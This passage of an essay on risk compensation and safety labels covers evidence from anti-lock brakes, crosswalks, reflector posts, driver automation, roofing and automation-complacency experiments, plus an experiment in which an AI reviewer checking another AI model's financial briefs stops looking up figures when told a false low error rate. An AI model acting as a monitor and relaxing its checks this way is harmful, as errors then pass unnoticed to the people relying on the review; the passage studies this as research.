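A checker can know the error rate exactly and still check too little for everyone else's good. Lijo's formula does not cover this case, because it treats excessive relaxation as a mistake about the error rate. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to verify the result. The worker and the institution value success, failure and effort differently, so an unbiased worker may delegate too much and verify too little for the institution,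 even when the AI raises the basic success rate. Small differences in how well workers verify can also produce sharply different behaviour, because the worker's best choice is to delegate everything or nothing.

The same thing can happen in Lijo's model. Suppose the organisation loses 600 minutes when a fault is missed, but the checker expects to lose only 100 of them. The checker's own q† is then 5/90, or 5.6%. When 10% of items are faulty, they check for 3 minutes instead of 12 and miss 56 faults per 1,000 items instead of 8.5. A checker who expected to lose the full 600 minutes but trusted the AI about 6.6 times too much would behave the same way. Telling the first checker the true error rate wouldn't change their behaviour, since they already know it. Anyone using an optimal-observer benchmark therefore has to specify whose losses it counts, and for a safety label these should usually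 include the patient's or customer's.

Reduced effort is also poor evidence that someone trusts an AI too much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. Yet they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. Someone can check less carefully because the AI seems sure, and then overrule it based on that check.

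### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, drafted briefs giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Lijo planted a single wrong figure in some of the drafts. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reviewed them and could look up lines in the companies' accounts. Checking a whole brief took nine lookups. The reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours (600 minutes). A full check therefore takes 27 minutes, and it saves time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

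In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts, but it nearly always checked either everything or nothing. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews had no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Partial checks would have been useful, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

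Another part tested over-trust by having Lijo tell the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Using the time values in the instructions, the false reassurance saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

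The whole effect came from the reviewer checking less, not from a higher threshold for reporting problems. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing.

These results show that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer faster and worse, which matters where companies use one AI system to check another. They are weak evidence about people. The reviewer's instructions listed the costs, and it often wrote out the calculation, whereas a radiologist has no such figures and gets tired. The experiment tested only one reviewer model and used artificial errors. It also couldn't confirm that missed faults stay constant, because the reviewer found every planted error when it checked fully,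 using nine lookups.

### Break-even for 10,000 items

A safety regulator may prefer the simpler question of whether more faults get through with the labels than without them, because answering it doesn't require deciding how many minutes of checking a missed cancer is worth. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, and the AI labels 7,000 items safe, including 7 of the faulty ones. Without labels, a person who finds 80% of faults misses 20 of the 100.

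Suppose that with labels this person relaxes a lot on the items marked safe, so that their sensitivity there falls from 80% to 40%. On the other 3,000 items they are a little more alert, and it rises from 80% to 85%. They now miss 60% of 7 faults and 15% of 93:

0.60 × 7 + 0.15 × 93 = 4.2 + 13.95 ≈ 18.2.

That is fewer than the 20 missed without labels, even though the person finds only half as large a share of the faults on labelled items. If the labelled items had contained 30 faults instead of 7, a person checking the same way would miss 18 + 10.5 = 28.5 faults, over 40% more than without labels.

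Misses stay the same when the faults lost on labelled items equal the extra faults found on the rest:

break-even fall = rise in sensitivity on the rest × (faults not labelled safe ÷ faults labelled safe).

With 7 hidden faults, a rise of 5 percentage points in the person's sensitivity on unlabelled items makes up for a fall of 5 × 93/7, or about 66 points, on labelled ones. Sensitivity on labelled items could drop from 80% to 14% before the labels did harm. With 30 hidden faults, the same rise makes up for a fall of only 5 × 70/30, or about 12 points, from 80% to 68%. If the person were no more alert on the unlabelled items, any relaxation on the labelled ones would lead to more misses, however good the AI was.

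This formula doesn't include the number of sound items, so for given levels of human sensitivity, the break-even point depends on the AI's sensitivity and not on prevalence. A hospital with ten times as many cancers would have the same break-even point, though ten times as many women would be affected if staff went past it. Residual risk determines a separate matter, whether a labelled item is worth the time it takes to check.

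We can use Lijo's model to answer that question for the same population. If 1% of items are faulty and someone who checks optimally finds 80% of the faults, 0.2% of items still have an unfound fault, so that person's q† must be 0.2%. If κ is 5 minutes, finding a fault then saves about 42 hours, which is plausible for a software bug. The table compares what this person should do with the behaviour above.

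| | Label hides 7 faults | Label hides 30 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Misses without labels | 20 | 20 |
| Misses with 40% sensitivity on labelled items and 85% on the rest | 18.2 | 28.5 |
| Best sensitivity on labelled items | 0% | 53% |
| Best sensitivity on the rest | 94% | 91% |
| Misses with the best checking | 13 | 20 |
| Change in total checking time with the best checking | −49% | −21% |

With the more accurate label, the best policy is to skip the labelled items and spend nearly 14 minutes on each of the others, up from 8. The person who still finds 40% of faults on labelled items is checking those items too much, because they would find more faults by spending those hours, about 300 in total, on the unlabelled items. With the less accurate label, labelled and unlabelled items are both above q†, so the best checker saves a fifth of the time and still misses 20 faults.

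Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their fact-checkers without assuming any particular search curve. Under their best policy, the AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction in view. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases.

In mammography, the equivalent is a device that removes low-risk scans from radiologists' reading. This can reduce missed cancers only if the AI misses fewer cancers in those scans than radiologists would, or if radiologists use the time saved to read the remaining scans more accurately. The device also affects false alarms, which the break-even calculation leaves out. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) puts both kinds of error on one scale. In one published case, expected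 utility was slightly higher with the device, but the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. In another calculation, ruling out 30% of patients reduced expected utility by 5%, which the paper describes as potentially negligible.

All these calculations assume that faults in items labelled safe are as easy for a person to find as any others. They may well be harder, because a computer and a radiologist can both miss the same faint tumour. If people would find only 40% of these faults without the label, then finding 40% with it shows no loss of care. Comparing labelled with unlabelled items therefore can't show that people have become less careful. To show that, researchers have to give people the same items with and without the label.

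## Drivers and builders who are protected or told a place is safe

A study at a Munich taxi company in the early 1980s came close to this kind of test. Some of the company's cars had anti-lock brakes, and the rest were the same make with ordinary brakes. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer on a slippery road. Researchers assigned drivers to the cars at random, so careful drivers could not choose the safer kind.

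Engineers had good reason to expect antilock brakes to reduce crashes. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* cites an analysis of German crash records which predicted that severe crashes would fall by 10–15% if every car had antilock brakes.

### The Munich taxis

The company's taxis had 747 accidents in three years. Wilde reports in his book *Target Risk* that the cars with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were the taxi driver's fault and clearly more that were not. One likely reason is that a taxi that stops unusually quickly is easier to hit from behind.

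The researchers, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm, also measured how people drove. Without telling the drivers, they put accelerometers in ten cars with anti-lock brakes and ten without, and recorded 3,276 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the cars with anti-lock brakes. Part of this may be mechanical, because these brakes can slow a car more sharply on some surfaces.

Observers posing as ordinary passengers then took 113 trips of about 18 km each, 57 of them in cars with anti-lock brakes. Nobody told the observers which cars these were, and the drivers did not know they were being studied. According to Vrolix's summary, drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately, looked less far ahead and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. They also drove faster, though according to Wilde only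 at one of the four points where the observers noted the speed.

This is good evidence that the drivers took less care, but the effect on safety is less clear. In *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, Pfafferott makes too much of a small difference, writing that drivers with anti-lock brakes had "rather more - and not fewer - accidents" and that risk compensation explains this well. If the 747 accidents had split evenly between two groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% fewer accidents with the brakes to 15% more. The trial could therefore have missed a real reduction of 10%.

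Evans interprets the same trial as showing that the brakes reduced harm overall, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent. Wilde reports that crash severity did not differ between the two groups. Few city taxi crashes are serious, so a trial of this size can't resolve the disagreement.

The researchers followed the fleet for another year and again found no difference in the number or severity of accidents. But the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should help most. Accidents in the whole fleet fell sharply that year, after the company began charging drivers part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. This change had no comparison group, but the drop fits the economists' idea of moral hazard, since the drivers were now paying for some of the damage.

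### Crash records in the United States

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found more mixed results when it compared early cars with and without anti-lock brakes. Cars with them had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads and 14% fewer nonfatal ones. But Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) report in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* that these cars also had 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes and 19% more nonfatal ones.

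Evans used a switch at General Motors, where he worked. Seven of its models did not offer anti-lock brakes in 1991 but had them as standard in 1992. In Texas, the 1992 cars had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones, while the 1991 cars had 1,219 and 4,865. Comparing the two ratios gives

(579 ÷ 3,118) ÷ (1,219 ÷ 4,865) = 0.74.

Other 1992 cars also had fewer wet-road crashes relative to dry-road ones than 1991 cars did, by a factor of 0.90. Evans divided by 0.90 to adjust for this and got 0.82, so anti-lock brakes were associated with an 18% lower risk on wet roads relative to dry ones. Across five states, the reduction was 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Relative to other crashes, crashes with pedestrians were 22% lower and rollovers were 39% higher, but both estimates are much less certain.

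This method corrects for several differences between the cars, but Evans notes that it cannot separate the brakes' safety benefit from risk compensation. The ratio falls if the brakes prevent crashes on wet roads, and it also falls if drivers with better brakes become careless on dry ones.

His analysis of rear-end collisions gives more direct evidence of how people drove. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. Their drivers may not have been careless in the second case, since the car behind may have had worse brakes. Vrolix reports that the same research found that, on dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to run into a moving car ahead. Following too closely could explain this, but the margin of error was 15 points, so the evidence is weak.

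Farmer and colleagues, whose study Vrolix describes, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were in 24% more crashes that killed their own occupants, but in fewer that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. The shift of harm to pedestrians that Peltzman reported did not appear in this study either.

Later, better data suggested that the early alarm was excessive. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 for NHTSA. According to Trailer/Body Builders' *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*, they estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced cars' involvement in fatal crashes by 1%, with a 90% confidence interval from a 4% reduction to a 2% increase. The brakes reduced nonfatal crashes more, by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS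 effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). The summary quoted by Automotive Fleet says the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero because more vehicles ran off the road, while fewer hit pedestrians or, on wet roads, other vehicles.

Evans cites an analysis of Canadian insurance claims in which cars with anti-lock brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% larger. Here too, the gain and loss cancelled out, leaving the total cost about the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

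Differences in who buys which car can easily bias comparisons like these. In a survey by TRL, a British transport research laboratory, that drew about 21,000 replies, drivers of cars with anti-lock brakes reported about 10% fewer accidents a year than drivers of cars without them. The drivers with anti-lock brakes were also more likely to be middle-aged men, drove further and had cars with larger engines, so TRL had to model these differences to estimate the brakes' effect.

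### Carelessness or misuse

If cars with anti-lock brakes ran off the road more often, the reason could be that drivers felt safe and took bends too fast, or that they misused the brakes. A driver who panics, brakes hard and wrenches the wheel mostly slides straight ahead with ordinary brakes, because the front wheels lock. Anti-lock brakes let the car turn, so it may miss the obstacle and leave the road instead.

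NHTSA set up a research programme to choose between such explanations. As part of it, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speed of passing cars at several places in Ohio with a laser gun and filmed their number plates to look up which brakes each car had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was too small to rule out chance on either wet or dry roads. The researchers concluded that drivers do not adapt to these brakes in real traffic.

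That goes further than their data allow. Drivers can use up a safety margin by following the next car more closely as well as by driving faster. Vrolix describes a study of taxis driving between Oslo and its airport, in which drivers with anti-lock brakes stayed 2.2 seconds behind the car in front and those without stayed 2.8 seconds behind, a difference of 10 metres at 60 km/h. In a Canadian experiment with 81 drivers, those who had seen how much control the brakes gave them took a curve faster and braked harder. If the effect depends on such a demonstration, it may not appear among Ohio drivers who had never noticed what brakes they had.

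In a national telephone survey for the same NHTSA programme, most drivers had heard of anti-lock brakes, but many did not know what they did or whether their own car had them. Some misread the brake pedal's feedback when the system came on, which could lead them to react dangerously. Owners of cars with the brakes misunderstood them in similar ways and seemed to have more confidence in them.

But the misuse explanation also found little support. On test tracks and in a simulator, drivers who suddenly had to avoid a crash sometimes steered too much, but this did not send a significant number of them off the road. Tests of the brakes found shorter stopping distances on most surfaces. The exception was loose gravel, where stopping distances were 27% longer.

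Marberger (2007), in *Nutzerseitiger Fehlgebrauch von Fahrerassistenzsystemen* (a German report on how drivers misuse assistance systems), attributes the problem to drivers both overestimating how much safer the brakes made them and misunderstanding how the brakes worked. That seems the most plausible explanation for the early years. Shorter following distances probably offset part of the safety gain, but nobody has shown that carelessness caused the extra run-off-road crashes. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole gap between engineers' predictions and the actual results to risk compensation.

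### Painted crossings

A painted crosswalk is closer to a safety label than anything inside a car. Unlike brakes, the stripes don't change what a car can do, and they give pedestrians no physical protection. They mark where to cross, and a pedestrian may take them to mean that crossing there is safe.

In 1972 Bruce Herms, a traffic engineer in San Diego, published the study that started a long argument about this. He studied 400 intersections without traffic lights, each with one marked and one unmarked crossing over the same main road. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the marked crossings and 31 on the unmarked ones.

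Herms found nearly six times as many accidents on the marked side of intersections as on the unmarked side. Some of that gap is expected, because cities paint crossings where people want to cross. But only about three times as many pedestrians used the marked side, so the risk to each person crossing was still about twice as high. Comparing two sides of the same intersection rules out differences in the main road's width or traffic, but not differences between pedestrians. Children and old people may prefer a marked crossing, and may be more likely to get hit wherever they cross.

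Charles Zegeer and colleagues later compared 1,000 marked crossings with 1,000 similar unmarked ones in 30 US cities, again away from traffic lights and stop signs. They accounted for pedestrian numbers, traffic volume and the number of lanes. On two-lane roads, marking a crossing made no difference to the risk. On roads with more than two lanes that carried more than about 12,000 vehicles a day, marked crossings without other improvements had higher accident rates than unmarked ones.

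Paint may lead to accidents on roads with more lanes partly because drivers stop for people waiting at the stripes. A car stopped in the nearest lane hides the pedestrian from a driver coming up in the next lane. Zegeer and colleagues found that this kind of accident made up about 18% of those on marked crossings and none of those on unmarked ones. The pedestrian may also rely too much on the first driver's courtesy, but if carelessness were the only cause, one would expect paint to have some effect on two-lane roads too.

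Researchers who watched pedestrians before and after cities painted new crossings found no sign that they looked around less. The higher accident rate at painted crossings on wide, busy roads is fairly well established, but the popular explanation, that the stripes give pedestrians a false sense of security, is not. People still repeat that explanation as a finding from Herms's 1972 study, but it was a reasonable guess that he hadn't measured.

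Crosswalk stripes may be dangerous on a six-lane road even if they do no measurable harm on a quiet street. The residual risk behind a safety label also depends on the setting.

### Reflector posts in Finland

Finnish researchers paired similar country roads and randomly picked one of each pair to receive reflector posts, so that dangerous roads were no more likely to get them. The posts show drivers at night where the edge of the road runs. In autumn 1987 the researchers put posts every 60 metres along 548 km of road and left another 586 km as it was.

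Veli-Pekka Kallberg's *Reflector Posts* reports that with reflector posts in place, drivers went faster in the dark on narrow, winding and hilly roads with a limit of 80 km/h, in places by 5 to 10 km/h. Injury accidents in darkness rose by 40–60% on these roads. On better roads with a limit of 100 km/h, the posts had little effect on driving or accidents.

Injury accidents on dark country roads are rare, so the size of this increase is probably uncertain. But the measured rise in speed supports the finding that accidents increased, and random selection makes that finding hard to dismiss. Higher speed may explain only part of the increase. By a common rule of thumb in road safety, injury accidents rise with the square of average speed, so going from 80 to 85 km/h would mean 13% more accidents, and going to 90 would mean 27% more. If the accident figures are about right, drivers may also have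 paid less attention, or the fastest drivers may have sped up by more than the average.

The posts accurately showed drivers where the road went, but they did nothing about ice, elk or people walking along the verge, which are also reasons to slow down on a dark, winding road. If drivers had been relying on one general feeling of uncertainty to keep them careful about all of these, seeing the bends more clearly would make them less careful about the other hazards. This is my best guess at the mechanism, which the trial didn't test. A label that covers only some kinds of fault could have the same effect on someone checking code.

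Road lighting also helps drivers see and lets them go faster, but it shows them hazards such as elk as well as the road. A systematic review that Vrolix describes found that lighting a previously dark road reduced fatal accidents in darkness by 64% on average and injury accidents by 28%, although about a fifth of the individual estimates showed an increase in accidents.

How much of the road has markings may also matter. In Swedish research, drivers adapted their speed to bends better when only the bends had posts, though drivers said they preferred posts along the whole road.

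An OECD expert group cited by Pfafferott thought that drivers adapt to a safety measure when they notice it or hear about it, and when it gives them quick feedback, gives them more freedom to act and makes them feel safer. Reflector posts meet all these conditions on a winding road but few of them on a straight one, where drivers could already go as fast as they liked. A label such as "normal" on a scan would seem to meet them too, except that the quick feedback is about the time saved, not about missed cancers.

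### Cars that drive part of the way

Partial driving automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. While the system is running, the absence of an alarm implicitly labels the next stretch of road as safe.

In 2020 Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, and colleagues published a study of 20 volunteers who drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Half had a Volvo that could both steer and keep its distance from the car ahead. At first these drivers were about as attentive with the system on as when driving themselves. By the end of the month they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel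 as when driving manually.

Some relaxation is reasonable after a month without trouble, but a month is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A driver who has gone 1,500 km without a failure can be 95% confident only that failures happen less than about once every 500 km. One failure every 500 km would be alarming in a system whose failures can kill, and the driver could not distinguish that rate from one a thousand times lower on this evidence.

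Vrolix describes a simulator experiment with adaptive cruise control, an older system that controls only speed and distance. Drivers came up behind a stationary queue, which the system was not designed to detect. Those using it braked too late and crashed more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about this limitation. In another simulator experiment, four out of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. On a test track, drivers using it were about a third less likely to respond in time when the brake lights of the car ahead came on.

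Drivers may not realise that they are taking less care. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people drove about 6 km in a simulator, with or without automation. Those with automation rated their awareness of the situation higher, but they travelled further before reacting to both predictable hazards, such as a car indicating, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. In Klebelsberg's terms, subjective safety went up as objective safety went down. Asking people how carefully they are checking is therefore a poor way to measure their care.

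Alarms can also encourage people to enter situations they would otherwise avoid. Marberger cites a European project in which drivers tried a system that warned them when they were getting sleepy. About a third said they would drive longer while tired with the system than without it. They would be treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that it was safe to continue.

Marberger also tested three warning systems in a simulator. One, which warned of collisions ahead, led to a few statistically significant changes towards riskier driving. Some participants read a simple description of their system, and others read one that included warnings about its limits. Which description they read made no detectable difference to how they drove. If that is typical, a disclaimer under a safety label will do little to keep people alert.

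The effect of all this on crashes is much less clear. In 2024 the insurers' institute reported no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents them. The same year, NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to have played a part. Downes mentions a 2016 case in which the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes with Autopilot on. Neither he nor the car responded to a truck crossing their path.

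These cases show that inattention while using automation can kill people. We can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody counts the times automation prevented a crash that an inattentive driver would have had without it. Drivers also mostly use these systems on motorways, which are safer per kilometre than other roads, so simply comparing crashes with the system on and off makes it look safer than it is.

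### Roofers with guardrails and ropes

Construction workers who relax too much on a roof put themselves at risk of falling. *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* (de la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh, 2023) describes an experiment designed to test whether this risk keeps them careful.

Participants laid asphalt shingles on a real roof with a slope of 27 degrees. A virtual environment made the roof seem about 20 feet (6 metres) above the ground. They worked under three levels of protection, which included guardrails along the edge and a fall-arrest system that would catch them if they slipped. The researchers tracked their movements and physiological responses.

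With more protection, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time where they could fall. Risk-taking rose by "as much as 55%", which is the largest increase rather than the average, and the researchers' article gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error. Participants also knew they were not really six metres up. This could have made them bolder throughout, but it is less obvious why it would make them bolder specifically with a guardrail. The finding that protection increased risk-taking is therefore more convincing than the estimate of how much.

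How much of the benefit a 55% increase in risky behaviour cancels depends on how well the equipment works. Suppose the guardrails and ropes cut the risk of death per minute near the edge by 90%. A worker who spends 55% more time there would face 0.1 × 1.55, or about 16%, of the original risk. If the equipment cut the risk per minute by only 30%, the same worker would face 0.7 × 1.55, or about 109%, of the original risk. A cut of about 35% would leave the worker's total risk unchanged.

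De la Garza and colleagues also give an example in which safe behaviour spread. Pizza delivery drivers at one shop helped set a goal of stopping completely at 80% of intersections, while managers at another shop imposed the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who helped set it also began to use their seat belts and indicators more. The researchers think people compensate less when they feel they chose the precaution. Two shops are not much evidence, but the idea seems worth testing on people who check labelled items.

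### Estimates of the offset

To calculate Evans's f, which is −1 when the whole gain disappears, we need a forecast of what a measure would have done if nobody had changed their behaviour. For anti-lock brakes, the German forecast of 10–15% fewer severe crashes is a rough starting point, though it covered a different country and a different mix of crashes from the US data.

| Case | What happened | Rough value of f |
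|---|---|---|
| Munich taxis, all accidents | No clear change | About −1, but very uncertain |
| Anti-lock brakes in US cars, fatal crashes | 1% fewer | About −0.9 |
| Anti-lock brakes in US cars, nonfatal crashes | 6% fewer | −0.4 to −0.6 |
| Marked crossings on two-lane roads | No difference | −1 if the paint should have helped |
| Marked crossings on wide, busy roads | More accidents | Below −1 if the paint caused them |
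| Reflector posts on narrow Finnish roads | 40–60% more injury accidents in darkness | Below −1 |
| Partial driving automation | No convincing reduction in crashes | No usable estimate |
| Roofing, if protection prevents 90% of deaths | Up to 55% more risk-taking | About −0.06 |
| Roofing, if protection prevents 30% of deaths | Up to 55% more risk-taking | About −1.3 |

The values for anti-lock brakes probably overstate how much care drivers gave up, because they also include steering mistakes, collisions from behind and any over-optimism in the forecast. Given the confidence interval for fatal crashes, f could be anywhere from about −0.6 to −1.2.

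For the reflector posts, we can tell that f was below −1 without a precise forecast, because accidents went up. If the posts would have prevented a tenth of night-time injury accidents at unchanged speeds, a 50% increase means an f of −6, or −2.5 if they would have prevented a third. The exact number means little, but this is the best randomised evidence here that people can respond to accurate safety information in a way that leaves them worse off.

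However, Evans's formula fits safety labels badly. A label on a scan or a code change has no effect unless people respond to it, so the engineering change is zero and f cannot be calculated. Researchers can instead count the faults people miss with and without labels, which is easier in a laboratory than on a road.

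## Experiments on monitoring automated systems and labelled items

In a laboratory, researchers can decide which problems a machine misses and give another group the same problems without the machine. Most of these experiments test an implicit safety label, the absence of a warning from a machine that is supposed to give warnings. Far fewer explicitly mark items as safe. Some well-known studies of people working with AI tested neither kind of label, because the AI recommended what to do instead of ruling out a problem.

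### Silent failures in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine was meant to detect malfunctions, and they had to handle any it missed. For some participants, the routine always detected the same share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes.

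After about 20 minutes, people whose routine's reliability stayed constant detected about a third of its failures, compared with roughly four-fifths for people whose routine's reliability kept changing. Average reliability was about the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why one group relaxed more. More likely, the changing routine's bad stretches kept reminding people to check it. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

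That experiment compared two kinds of automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared having an automated aid with not having one, which matters more for safety labels. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events needed a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

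| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In this test of an implicit safety label, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them.

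Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than students without it. If they had kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it would have had to miss about 16 events instead of 6 before they lost this advantage. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of the published article that people without the aid did better, which is true of the events the aid got wrong.

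The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also didn't put the attention they saved into the joystick task, where the two groups did about equally well. In the search model, people check too little because they think the AI is better than it is, or because someone else suffers from the mistakes. Neither explanation fits these students, who underrated the aid and had nobody else to bear the consequences, though missing a gauge in a class exercise had little effect on them.

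Skitka, Mosier and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two-person crews, who missed unannounced events as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so training may not be enough to fix over-relaxation.

### An explanation based on attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such results to where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks attends first to those that go wrong immediately if neglected, such as steering. They can put off checking an automated task, usually without harm. Each time nothing goes wrong, it becomes easier to look away for longer, until they notice a failure and return to checking. If failures are rare or hard to see, little stops them from checking less and less.

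This explains both findings of the 1993 experiment, that constant reliability was worse and that the problem vanished when people had nothing else to do. It also explains how people can neglect a machine they don't especially trust. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Many of the experiments they reviewed still did not compare people with an optimal observer.

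People can look at the right information without paying attention to it. In some experiments, people opened information that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid. In those cases, counting glances or clicks would overstate how carefully they had checked.

A radiologist working through a list of labelled scans has to open and close each one, whereas someone monitoring a row of gauges doesn't need to act until something goes wrong. A scan is therefore probably harder to neglect completely than a gauge, but it is easy to give it only a few seconds when 50 others are waiting.

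### False alarms also affect trust in silence

Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance leads to the prediction that a system's missed problems will reduce only people's reliance on the absence of an alarm, while its false alarms will reduce only their compliance with alarms.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, with people flying simulated drones under a heavy workload. One group had no help monitoring the aircraft's systems, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where people looked, and the results were consistent with Meyer's distinction.

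Later results were less clear-cut. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and hurt overall performance more. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, found a similar asymmetry. How far people relaxed when the system indicated no problem depended partly on how often its alarms were wrong, even though false alarms have no bearing on whether an all-clear is right. Researchers therefore still use both concepts but no longer treat them as independent.

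This asymmetry can lead people to take less care when the risk is higher. Suppose two systems sort 1,000 items, 10 of them faulty. The first raises 100 alarms and misses one fault, so one in 900 of the unflagged items is faulty. The second raises 20 alarms and misses three faults, so about one in 327 is faulty. People annoyed by false alarms would relax more with the second system, although its unflagged items are nearly three times as likely to be faulty.

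Rice and McCarley (2011) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses only because a siren is more noticeable than silence. In their simulated baggage-screening task, an aid gave a written verdict on every X-ray, including those it judged clear, and people learned after each one whether they had been right. False alarms still discouraged people from using the aid more than misses did. The "clear" verdict was very close to an explicit safety label, as were the green cues in the experiment described earlier, but in both experiments the label was wrong far more often than a useful one would be.

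People can also get worse at finding faults in labelled items even if they don't trust the label. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A safety label that works leaves few faults among the labelled items, so anyone who checks those items separately is searching for something much rarer. In the example of 10,000 items, the prevalence of faults falls from 1% overall to 0.1% among the labelled items. Wolfe's figures stop at 1%, so it is uncertain how much further sensitivity would drop.

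### Graded alarms

The closest laboratory match to a rating of low, medium or high risk is a likelihood alarm, which gives one signal when a problem is probable and a weaker one when it is only possible. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared how people responded to this alarm and to an ordinary on-off alarm while doing a second task.

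With the graded alarm, people reported more trust, complied more with alarms and did better at both tasks. In some conditions they could look at the underlying data before responding, which improved their decisions with either alarm. Access to the data worsened their performance on the second task only with the ordinary alarm, because they couldn't tell which alerts were worth checking.

The result is encouraging for a "medium" rating, which seems to help people check the items they are most likely to learn from. It is much weaker evidence about a "low" rating, because such an alarm helps mainly by separating strong alerts from weak ones. Research on news headlines suggests that an item rated "low" might look safer when nearby items are rated "medium" or "high".

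### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed Americans true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. In an experiment with 5,271 people, the warnings made marked headlines seem less accurate, but unmarked headlines seemed more accurate than they did to a control group that saw no warnings. The absence of a warning acted as an implicit safety label, and the control group makes this a direct test of its effect.

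A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would share. Without any warnings, they would have shared 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, people would have shared 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the unmarked false ones. If these rates stayed the same, fact-checkers would have to mark about 32% of all false headlines before the warnings reduced sharing overall:

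(36.2 − 29.8) ÷ (36.2 − 16.1) ≈ 0.32.

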